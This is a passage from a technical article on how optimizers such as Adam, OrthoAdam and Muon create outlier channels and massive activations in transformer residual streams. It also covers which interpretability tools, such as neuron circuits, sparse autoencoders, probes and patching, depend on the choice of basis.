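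Adam would produce this pattern. It keeps separate averages for each weight, so it singles out the axes that the layers' weights are written in, whatever axes the stream uses. If all the layers share those axes, they can all enlarge the same few channels. If each layer has its own axes, a channel that one layer enlarges is a random mixture of channels in the next layer's axes, so the effect can't build up.

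These transformers reached their normal loss without outlier channels, which suggests that the channels are a side effect of training.

Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the effect to Adam. They had ruled out the alternatives they could think of, and Adam was the strongest axis-dependent operation left, but they had not trained a model with a different optimizer. Some mechanism they had not considered could also have depended on the weights' axes.

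### Training without Adam

In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream passed 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a very small model.

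This is strong evidence that the optimizer matters, but SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of axes. It also trains language models much more slowly and doesn't adapt its step sizes, so the outliers could come from fast training or from adaptive steps in general. He and colleagues partly address the question of speed by comparing the two optimizers on an image-classification task that both learned at a similar pace. SGD still produced smaller outliers.

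*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared more optimizers on a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on web text. The models in the table all had a single normalization gain and a modified attention function, explained below in the section on attention sinks. Kurtosis here is calculated about the mean of the coordinates, without subtracting 3, so a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

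| Optimizer | Running averages it keeps | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Gradient and squared gradient | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Squared gradient | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Gradient | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | None | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Both, in rotated axes | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others, so comparing perplexities isn't a fair test of efficiency. RMSProp drops Adam's momentum, which is its average of the gradient, but still divides each step by the square root of the average squared gradient. It also produces a kurtosis far above 3, so that division is enough to cause outliers, although momentum seems to make them larger.

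### Keeping Adam and turning its axes

Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to take adaptive steps without tying them to the network's own axes. It multiplies the gradient by a random rotation, updates Adam's two averages and computes the step in the rotated axes, then rotates the step back. The calculation is the same as in the worked example, which used a 45-degree rotation. Each block of parameters has its own rotation, fixed throughout training, so the blocks share no preferred axes. The method resembles the independent-rotations experiment, but it applies the rotations in the optimizer and leaves the network unchanged.

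OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis to 3.0 at nearly the same perplexity as Adam. Adaptive steps therefore produce outlier channels only when the adaptation happens along axes that the layers share.

The result held in larger models when Kaul and colleagues combined OrthoAdam with the modified attention function. With ordinary Adam and ordinary attention, kurtosis on tokens after the first rose with model size, from 78 at 60 million parameters to 352 at 1.4 billion. With both changes, it was 3.0 in the largest model, and perplexity fell from 13.4 to 13.3. The fall in kurtosis that the paper highlights, from 1,657 to 3.1, is for the first token of each sequence. The changes slowed training by up to 20% in the smaller models and not at all in the largest, and used up to 5% more memory.

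However, OrthoAdam didn't remove outliers in every architecture. When Kaul and colleagues gave each channel its own normalization gain again, as Llama models do, the kurtosis was 381 even with OrthoAdam, and with standard LayerNorm it was 188. Adam's preference for the weights' axes is enough to create outlier channels in a model with a single gain, but per-channel gains can apparently create them without that preference. Changing only the optimizer may therefore not remove the outliers.

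### Massive activations and attention sinks

An outlier channel is large on many or most tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate phenomenon, in which single values in the residual stream are far larger still but occur on only a few tokens. Under the paper's definition, a *massive activation* exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median size.

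In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in two channels, and only on the first token and the first period or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median activation is 0.2. They appear abruptly after the second layer and stay almost constant until near the end of the network. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces massive activations to a single layer, and links them to that layer's normalization and weights.

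Sun and colleagues also looked for outlier channels, using a version of the rule from Dettmers and colleagues. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

Massive activations are closely tied to *attention sinks*, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of the text. An attention head scores every earlier token and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes the weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place for this weight because it is the only one that every other token can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues let all tokens attend to the first ten, one of those ten still dominated, but it was not always the first.

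Their modified function, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i)=\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

If two tokens both have a score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.5, while softmax-1 gives each about 0.007, which lets the head attend to almost nothing.

The 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models show the separate effects of the two changes. The last column is the percentage of cases in which an attention head gave the first token more weight than any other token.

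| Training | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | First token dominates attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, softmax | 515 | 142 | 53% |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 2% |
| OrthoAdam, softmax | 446 | 20 | 42% |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10 | 7 | 2% |

Softmax-1 removed the attention sink but did not change the outlier channels on the other tokens. OrthoAdam greatly reduced those channels, but most of the attention sink remained. Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two phenomena are unrelated and need separate fixes.

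That conclusion is a little too strong. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis on tokens other than the first at 170, and only the combination with softmax-1 brought it down to 7. The high first-token kurtosis with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax is also hard to explain. It means the first token's huge values still lay on particular channels, even though the optimizer no longer had any axes that the layers shared.

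Models that develop massive activations depend on them. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, perplexity became infinite. When they replaced each one with its average over many texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The values therefore act as constants and carry almost no information about the text being processed. Models trained with extra, learned constants inside the attention layers didn't develop massive activations.

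Anyone measuring the residual stream has to account for these tokens. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token from their comparison of channels because its huge size inflated their results.

### How does a channel grow?

The experiments identify Adam as a cause, but they don't explain how it enlarges a few particular channels. In the worked example, Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount, so it spreads the change more evenly over the channels than the gradient does. That alone would seem to make the channels more alike rather than enlarge a few of them.

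Later steps behave differently because the averages then include earlier gradients. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.1 on every step, and another has a gradient that alternates between 1 and −1. Adam moves the first weight by the full $\alpha$ each time, since its average gradient equals its root-mean-square gradient. The second weight hardly moves, because its average gradient is close to zero. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each parameter receives half of the steady signal's power and half of the noise's. Along each new axis, the average gradient has magnitude 0.07 and the root-mean-square gradient is 0.71. Adam's combined movement in the direction of the steady signal therefore falls from $\alpha$ to 0.14$\alpha$ per step.

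So Adam can amplify a weak but steady signal much more when the signal has its own axis than when it shares axes with noise. SGD would move equally fast in both cases. A channel that needs a constant push on nearly every input could grow this way. This is a toy calculation, though, and real outlier channels may have another origin.

Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models were those connected to the outlier channels, such as the weights that write to them from the attention layers and MLPs. Adam must therefore have given those weights unusually large total updates. In experiments by He and colleagues, a lower learning rate produced smaller outliers, and so did a larger $\epsilon$, which makes Adam less adaptive. In a model with 7 billion parameters, raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ cut the peak of their per-channel kurtosis from over 600 to under 10,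 but also slowed training considerably.

They also split the change in kurtosis at each training step into a part proportional to the learning rate and parts that depend on its higher powers. The latter parts accounted for most of the growth. A theory that treats training steps as infinitely small would leave them out.

He and colleagues connect the outliers to the tendency of different tokens' activation vectors to become very similar in trained transformers. For example, if four tokens in four channels all have the vector (2, 0, 0, 0), the per-channel kurtosis is 4, the maximum. Rotating the vectors so that all four become (1, 1, 1, 1) lowers the kurtosis to 1 but makes every channel an exact copy of the others. Their mathematical identity shows that this trade-off is general. The similarity between tokens fixes the sum of two terms, one measuring how uneven the channels are and the other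 how correlated they are, and a rotation changes only how that sum is divided.

In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the highest kurtosis (over 1,000) also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity that peaked above 0.8 (identical vectors score 1). High similarity allows outlier channels but does not require them, and He and colleagues found that the link between the two depends on the kind of optimizer. They also suspect that the most extreme outliers need both an Adam-like optimizer and normalization before each layer, since changing either one shrinks them. They write that the mechanisms "remain largely unknown".

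### Do the channels carry meaning?

Dettmers and colleagues found that zeroing outlier channels badly damages a trained model, so the model uses what those channels contain. But that content may not need a channel of its own, because the shared-rotation model reached the same loss with the same kind of content spread over the whole stream. Zeroing a few channels in that model would have removed only a small part of each piece of content.

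Kaul and colleagues suggest that outlier channels are artifacts of the optimizer and represent nothing meaningful in the input, because the same channels are large regardless of the text. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to quantize, treats the directions as meaningful and only their extreme size as an artifact.

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight language models and found between 4 and 38 channels in each whose values were extreme on at least half of all inputs. Pythia-12B had 36 such channels out of 5,120. Setting them to zero cut its next-token prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 randomly chosen channels made almost no difference.

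In the reverse experiment, which kept only the 36 channels, the model predicted 195 different tokens over 50,000 passages, compared with about 7,500 normally, and its most common prediction was "the". The channels add a roughly constant bonus to the scores of frequent words. When a rarer word fits better, the other 5,084 channels have to outweigh that bonus. The bonus is a sensible default because "the" and "a" alone were the right answer 7.5% of the time.

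These channels therefore have a function, but they carry little information about the text the model is reading. Five of the eight models showed this pattern, but in two of the others, removing the outlier channels hardly affected accuracy. Most of the last-layer outlier channels were not outliers in earlier layers, so the finding may not apply there.

The training history of Pythia-12B suggests that the model learned to boost frequent words before most of its outlier channels appeared. After 500 steps it already overpredicted words like "the" and "and", but it had only one outlier channel. Many more appeared at around 3,000 to 4,000 steps, when removing them began to reduce accuracy. The model also needs this boost on nearly every input, so it would fit the steady signal in the toy calculation.

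A separate question is whether channels of ordinary size carry meaning. De Varda and colleagues measured a small advantage for the native axes over random rotations, but outlier channels could account for part of it. Each rotated axis mixes all the channels, so a few very large ones can dominate it and hide what the others carry, which lowers the rotated score. The advantage appeared for every kind of linguistic property they tested, including grammaticality, word endings and the emotional tone of words, though not in every model. It ranged from 0.018 for grammaticality to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people associate a word with each of the senses. They also scaled all channels to the same spread and trained linear models to predict these properties from the activations. The weights were concentrated on fewer axes in the native basis than after random rotations.

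Large values and meaningful axes may develop separately. In Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, the native axes gained most of their advantage after about 30,000 training steps, long after the outlier channels appeared in Pythia-12B. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size, but it is a reason not to assume that removing the outliers would also remove whatever meaning the axes have.

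De Varda and colleagues propose that Adam might also be responsible for the meaningful axes. Adam separately rescales the update to each weight between an MLP neuron and a residual-stream channel. If a channel gets most of its input from a few neurons, it will respond to roughly the same things as those neurons. The elementwise nonlinearity already gives neurons a privileged basis, so the stream would inherit a weak copy of it. They have not tested this idea, but one could check whether the channels that match best between models are also the ones that get most of their input from a few well-matched neurons.

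## Which interpretability tools need the basis

One can test whether an interpretability tool depends on the axes by rotating the activations at random, refitting the tool and checking whether its results change. A rotation loses no information, so a tool that learns its own directions can adjust to it, but a tool that examines one coordinate at a time can't, because each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones. The table applies this test to the common tools, separately for the two places where alignment occurs.

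| Tool | Needs alignment with neurons | Needs alignment with residual channels | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons and circuits of neurons | Yes | No | A few neurons account for each behaviour |
| Single residual channels | No | Yes | Channels that carry meaning, not just large values |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | No | Sparse features |
| Transcoder | No | No | Sparse features, and an MLP that a wide ReLU layer can imitate |
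| Linear probe or steering vector | No | No | A property that corresponds to a direction |
| Sparse probe on a few coordinates | Yes, on neurons | Yes, on channels | The same as a linear probe |
| Attention-head analysis | No | No | Heads with distinct functions |
| Patching of whole vectors | No | No | Nothing further |
| Patching of single coordinates | Yes, on neurons | Yes, on channels | Nothing further |

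### Circuits made of neurons

A *circuit* is a small set of a network's components that together produce a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, looked for circuits of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. One task was to match a verb to its subject, so that "The secretaries near the cars" continues with "have" rather than "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two verbs' scores and selected the neurons that contributed most. Then they replaced every other neuron's activation with its average over the dataset. If the circuit is good, the difference in scores survives this replacement but disappears when the circuit's own neurons are averaged instead.

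Arora and colleagues compared two sets of coordinates from the same MLPs: the hidden neurons, and the output after the second matrix has mapped them back to the residual stream. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of output coordinates. The output is a linear function of the neurons, so it contains no information that they lack, and the most obvious explanation for the gap is the choice of axes. The paper offers the privileged basis only as a hypothesis. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as depth: the most important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the important neurons were spread across all layers. Randomly rotating the neuron activations would be a cleaner test, because it would change only the axes.

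Earlier circuit studies had used the MLP outputs as their "neuron" baseline, which made neurons look worse than they are. Even with the right coordinates, neurons matched SAE features only after Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each neuron's contribution. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several intermediate activation values. Their replacement, RelP, computes a single gradient in a copy of the model that treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for the given input. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the verb behaviour almost perfectly.

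In a second test, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons. They hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, rescaling one "say a capital" neuron usually changed the top answer from the capital to the state. The hand-picking weakens the example, and they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But the interventions show that single neurons can have specific, predictable effects, and a random rotation of the layer would spread each effect over thousands of coordinates.

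Training can also make a model's axes easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the resulting circuits, both neurons and residual-stream channels often correspond to natural concepts. Forcing weights to zero privileges the stream's axes by design, because rotating a sparse matrix usually makes it less sparse. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has two zeros, and rotating it by 53 degrees leaves none. The sparser models are less capable for their size. A reply, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also gives evidence that pruning a model to isolate a circuit can produce one that misrepresents how the model works.

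### Sparse autoencoders under rotation

Most features are spread over many neurons, as Nanda's dictionary showed, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that there is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to lie on its axes. A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions instead. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, define it for an activation vector $x$ as

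$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d,$$

and train it to minimize the average over many activation vectors of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|.$$

The encoder $W_e$ computes the feature strengths $f$, and the decoder $W_d$ uses them to reconstruct the activation vector as $\hat x$. Each column of the decoder is one feature's direction and has length 1. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the feature strengths, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

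Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss 21% as much as setting them all to zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), describing work from 2024, applied the same approach to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

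Now suppose that a rotation $R$ turns every activation vector $x$ into $Rx$. We rotate the SAE to match:

$$W_e'=W_eR^{\top},\qquad W_d'=RW_d,\qquad b_d'=Rb_d,\qquad b_e'=b_e.$$

Since $R^{\top}R$ is the identity, the feature strengths don't change:

$$f'=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_eR^{\top}(Rx-Rb_d)+b_e\big)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)=f.$$

The reconstruction becomes $RW_df+Rb_d=R\hat x$. Rotations preserve lengths, so the error $\lVert Rx-R\hat x\rVert$ equals $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert$ and the decoder's columns still have length 1. The L1 penalty is the same because the feature strengths are the same.

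For example, a feature along (1, 0) with an encoder bias of −1 has a strength of 5 − 1 = 4 on the activation vector (5, 0). The reconstruction is (4, 0), which is off by 1. After the 53-degree rotation, the activation vector is (3, 4) and the encoder's weights are (0.6, 0.8). The strength is again 1.8 + 3.2 − 1 = 4, and the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), with an error of (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1.

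Every SAE for the original activations therefore has a counterpart for the rotated ones with the same features and the same loss, and vice versa, so the best possible SAE doesn't depend on the axes. McCann came close to testing this experimentally by transferring feature dictionaries between models with a single rotation.

The SAE's privileged basis is in its own hidden layer, where the ReLU and the L1 penalty act on each feature separately. Reconstruction error alone would not determine the features. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this for a linear autoencoder whose decoder $W$ has perpendicular columns of length 1. Replacing $W$ with $WQ$, where $Q$ is any rotation of the features, leaves every reconstruction unchanged because $WQ(WQ)^{\top}=WW^{\top}$, but the new features are mixtures of the old ones. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation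 Learning* (2026) explains that the reconstruction error of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, has the same ambiguity. But rotating the features generally destroys their sparsity, so a method that requires sparsity can distinguish the original features from the rotated ones.

### Finding directions without axes

A sparsity penalty can find the right directions only if the data contain information about them. Suppose a layer represents two independent features in perpendicular directions. If their strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$ both follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the probability density of an activation vector is proportional to $e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the vector's distance from the origin. The distribution is therefore the same after any rotation, so no method can recover the two directions from the activations,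 however much data there is.

If each feature is instead present 10% of the time, the cloud is shaped like a cross. About 81% of the points are at the origin, 18% are on one of the two lines, and 1% are elsewhere. The arms show the feature directions, however they are rotated relative to the coordinate axes.

The L1 penalty is lower along those arms. Take two features of strength 5, as in the earlier ReLU example. A single feature costs 5 if the dictionary has the correct directions. If the dictionary's directions are off by 53 degrees, the same activation vector has coordinates (3, 4) and costs 7, counting absolute values. When both features are present, however, the correct directions cost 10 and the wrong ones, with coordinates (−1, 7), cost only 8. If each feature is present with probability $p$, the average cost is $10p$ for the correct directions and $14p-6p^2$ for the wrong ones. The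 correct directions are cheaper only when $p$ is below two thirds. (This ignores the bias $b_d$, which could absorb a feature that is almost always on.)

Kurtosis shows the same thing. Here it is the kurtosis of the activations along one direction over many inputs, not of one vector over its coordinates as in the earlier sections. If two independent features have the same variance and the same excess kurtosis $\kappa$, a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first has an excess kurtosis of

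$$\kappa\,(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta).$$

This score equals $\kappa$ along either feature and falls to $\kappa/2$ halfway between them. Rare features have a large $\kappa$, so their directions stand out as peaks. For Gaussian features $\kappa$ is 0, so every direction scores 0. Independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions along which the data are as statistically independent as possible, depends on the same difference between Gaussian and non-Gaussian sources.

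With superposition, there are more feature directions than dimensions. For example, five features in two dimensions can point to the corners of a pentagon. Bricken and colleagues note that recovering the strengths of so many features from so few coordinates would be impossible in general, and works only because few features are active at once.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a test resembling the Gaussian case, feeding trained models fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding. SAEs often reconstructed the resulting activations much less accurately than those from real text. The test matches the theory only loosely, because the model's layers had already processed the noise.

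Continuous features would also cause trouble for SAEs. If a model represented the time of day as a point on a circle, the activations would form a ring in which no direction stood out. An SAE could cover the ring with 8 features or with 16, and neither set would be more correct. Something like this may already happen. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a text encoding for data, in a dictionary of 512 features, and three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encoded ordinary text. They suggest that continuous families of features might explain why features keep splitting as dictionaries grow. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) looks for such families directly, using autoencoders whose units are curved surfaces instead of single directions.

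Sparse autoencoders therefore depend more on the statistics of features than on the choice of axes. An optimizer that only rotated the residual stream would not make them less effective, but an architecture that made features dense or continuous could make them fail, even if it left the neuron axes unchanged.

### Transcoders

A *transcoder* has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a wide, sparsely active ReLU layer. It therefore replaces the MLP's computation and doesn't just describe its activations. The input and output are both vectors in the residual stream, so if the stream rotates, rotating the transcoder's encoder and decoder as before keeps its features and loss the same. The transcoder never uses the MLP's hidden neurons, so it doesn't need features to align with them.

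How closely a transcoder can match an MLP depends on the kind of function the MLP computes. An MLP with 2,048 ReLU neurons is already a transcoder with 2,048 features and no error, although its features may not be sparse or easy to interpret. A ReLU transcoder cannot exactly copy a gated MLP or a layer whose nonlinearity depends only on the length of the vector, but a wide one can approximate them. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform that hosts interpretability tools, offers Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3, a model with gated MLPs. It is unknown whether transcoders would do as well on a layer without elementwise functions.

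Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea by letting features from one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers too. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes two ways to use them. A full replacement model substitutes the transcoders' reconstructions for all the MLP outputs. A local replacement model adds the reconstruction error back in, which keeps the original outputs for the input under study. Arora and colleagues replicated an earlier cross-layer transcoder result, the Dallas circuit, using neurons in a different model. Their six groups of neurons matched the earlier study's categories, so in this case a method that needs the neuron axes and one that doesn't led to much the same explanation.

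### Probes, steering, heads and patching

A *linear probe* predicts a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from a weighted sum of activations, $w\cdot x$. If we rotate the activations by $R$, the rotated weights $Rw$ give the same prediction, because $(Rw)\cdot(Rx)=w\cdot x$. Rotating a steering vector $v$ along with the activations also preserves its effect, because adding $Rv$ to $Rx$ gives $R(x+v)$.

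*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* points out that rotation matters if the probe may use only a few coordinates. Suppose feature A lies on the first axis with strength 5. A probe that uses only the first coordinate finds 5 whether or not feature B is present. After the 53-degree rotation, the first coordinate is 3 when A is alone and −1 when B is present too. The information is still there, but the probe now needs both coordinates to recover it. Researchers use sparse probes to show that a property sits in particular neurons or channels, so they want the results to depend on the axes.

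Probes also work on models trained without Adam. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, fitted probes to each layer of models trained with Adam, SGD or Muon, a newer optimizer that the next section describes. On corrupted inputs, the probes separated the correct answer from the alternatives by a larger margin in the Muon models.

Rotating an attention head's queries and keys together doesn't change its attention pattern, as noted in the first section, so an analysis of attention patterns doesn't need meaningful coordinates inside the head. It does need the division into heads, because the softmax acts on each head's scores separately and mixing two heads would change what the model computes. Heads resemble neurons in this respect, and each may likewise have several functions. In *Further investigation of attention superposition*,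 Jermyn, Olah and Conerly trained a toy model on data generated from several attention patterns, with fewer heads than patterns. The patterns shared heads in arrangements much like those of features that share neurons in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. Copying a whole vector has the same effect in any axes, but the effect of copying a single coordinate depends on the axes. Suppose the activations are (5, 0) in a run where only A is present and (0, 5) in a run where only B is. Copying the first coordinate from the second run into the first gives (0, 0), which removes only A. In rotated axes, the two vectors are (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and the same operation gives (−4, 4). In the original axes that is (0.8, 5.6), so the patch has removed most of A and added B at more than full strength.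 An experimenter who didn't know about the rotation would conclude that the two features were linked.

### Comparing SAEs across models

The rotation argument shows that the best possible SAE doesn't depend on the axes, but training may not find that SAE. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs with Adam, as is common, and Adam scales its steps separately along each axis. An SAE trained on rotated activations could therefore learn different features.

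Even without a rotation, SAEs vary a lot from run to run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed. Only 30% of the features appeared in both SAEs. In an experiment on rotated axes, the difference would have to be larger than this variation between seeds before one could attribute it to Adam. SAE training also doesn't require Adam, since the autoencoders in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* used Muon and converged up to five times faster.

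Outlier channels cause a different problem, because reconstruction error squares the values and so gives large ones much more weight. If 20 of a stream's 1,280 channels have values of size 20 and the rest have values of size 1, the 20 outliers account for 86% of the squared length. An SAE that reproduced only those channels would seem to explain most of the activation vector. Scores that first subtract each channel's mean ignore the constant part of the outliers, but any variation in them still counts heavily. A rotation doesn't help, because the few large directions stay just as large and the squared error is the same in all axes. Rescaling each channel to the same spread would reduce the problem, but it would also make the SAE's results depend on the axes.

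*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, reports a related effect in the middle layers of the residual stream. As models got larger, SAEs explained a larger share of the variance because the activations varied more. But running the larger models on the SAEs' reconstructions changed their behavior more. The post recommends judging an SAE by how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activations.

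No published study appears to compare SAE quality between otherwise identical models trained with different optimizers, or between the native and rotated axes of one model. The closest is *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, which trained 64 small vision transformers on images of traffic signs with varied training settings. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, had the largest influence on how SAEs behaved. A comparison between optimizers would be hard to interpret because the features could change along with the axes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that the optimizer affects how strongly a network relies on different features, even with identical training data. Rotating the activations of one fixed model would isolate the effect of the axes and take little compute.

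### High scores from untrained transformers

Any such comparison also needs a trustworthy measure of SAE quality. A popular one is the automatic interpretability score. A language model describes a feature based on examples of text that activate it, and then the same model or another uses the description to predict where else the feature is active.

Heap and colleagues tested whether this score can tell a trained transformer from a random one. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both normally trained versions and versions with random weights. The two versions scored similarly in many settings, though the gap was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Only the models given Gaussian noise as input scored near chance, as expected, since their activations were unrelated to the text that the descriptions were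 based on.

Features from random models get high scores because many respond to a single token, which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models. The researchers suggest that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are rare, and that a random network largely preserves that sparsity.

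Bricken and colleagues had seen the same problem in their one-layer model. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Human raters preferred the trained model's features, but the shuffled model had the higher median automatic score, again because of single-token features. Among features that responded to more than one token, the trained model scored higher. Heap and colleagues cite this study as a case where the automatic scores did separate trained from random models, which doesn't fit the overall medians in the study's appendix.

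So if SAEs trained on a model with a new optimizer or architecture got high automatic scores, that alone wouldn't prove that they had captured what the model learned. Researchers would also want to compare them with SAEs trained on a random model of the same design, and to intervene on the features to test whether they affect the output.

The random models do support the rotation argument, though. Random Gaussian weights favour no direction in the residual stream, but SAEs found sparse, describable directions there.

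### Directions privileged by content

Some recent work looks for special directions in the residual stream that aren't tied to coordinates. In a 2026 preprint and a LessWrong post, Guda starts from the direction of the token the model is about to predict, which is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. This reference direction therefore changes with the prediction. Guda removes it and splits what remains into groups by how much they vary across prompts. The group with the most variance, called D, had an effective dimension of only about 4 on a set of short questions. This dimension did not grow with model width, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 channels.

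To test what the groups do, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one group at a time, at every step as the model generated text. Rotating D changed the first token for 64% of prompts and often changed the kind of response, for example from continuing a story to offering to continue it. Rotating the group with the next most variance produced the first change after 5.6 tokens on average. For a random set of 12 directions, the first change came after about 23 tokens.

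The interpretation is less secure than the measurements. Directions with more variance hold larger values, so scrambling them moves the activation vector further, and this alone might explain why D has the fastest effect. Guda acknowledges that the random directions are not a clean control, and that nobody has yet repeated the analysis with another token's direction as the reference. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89 degrees from any given one, so a near-right angle is expected between the predicted token's direction and the directions of greatest variance, although Guda finds the measured angles of 84 to 87 degrees striking.

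This structure doesn't depend on the axes, whether or not "privileged" is the right word for it. If the residual stream rotates, the unembedding rows and the directions of greatest variance rotate with it, so every angle, variance and effect on the output stays the same. An optimizer that removed the outlier channels could change this structure by changing what the model learns, but removing the stream's preferred axes would not change it by itself.

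## What Muon and other matrix optimizers change

Adam singles out the channels of the residual stream because it rescales each weight separately. SGD doesn't do this, but it trains language models much more slowly. Some newer optimizers instead compute one update for a whole weight matrix, which lets them adapt their steps without using the matrix's axes. Muon, introduced in 2024, is the most prominent of them. Its updates favour no axis, but models trained with it can still have large outlier channels, because most training runs still use Adam for some parameters and normalization gains act on each channel separately.

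### How Muon works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, set out the procedure. For each weight matrix $W$, Muon keeps a running sum of gradients,

$$B_t=\mu B_{t-1}+G_t,$$

where $G_t$ is the current gradient and $\mu$ is usually 0.95. It then uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

$$B_t=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

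The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular output directions, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers called singular values. Each singular value gives the strength with which the matrix maps one input direction to one output direction. Muon sets all the singular values to 1 and takes a step of size $\eta$:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,UV^{\top}.$$

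SGD would move furthest along the directions with the strongest gradients. Muon moves equally far along all of them.

An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with the Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. The code by Jordan (2024) divides $B_t$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries to get a matrix $X$, then repeatedly replaces $X$ with

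$$aX+b\,(XX^{\top})X+c\,(XX^{\top})^2X.$$

Each round keeps $U$ and $V$ and changes every singular value $\sigma$ to $a\sigma+b\sigma^3+c\sigma^5$. Optax, an optimizer library, uses five rounds by default, with $a=3.4445$, $b=-4.775$ and $c=2.0315$.

For example, singular values of 3 and 1 become 0.95 and 0.32 after the division, and 0.75 and 1.13 after five rounds. Both are now roughly 1, and the large difference between the two directions is gone. Very small singular values grow by a factor of about 3.4 per round, or about 485 in total, so a value that starts below 0.002 doesn't reach 1.

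### Rotating the matrix rotates the update

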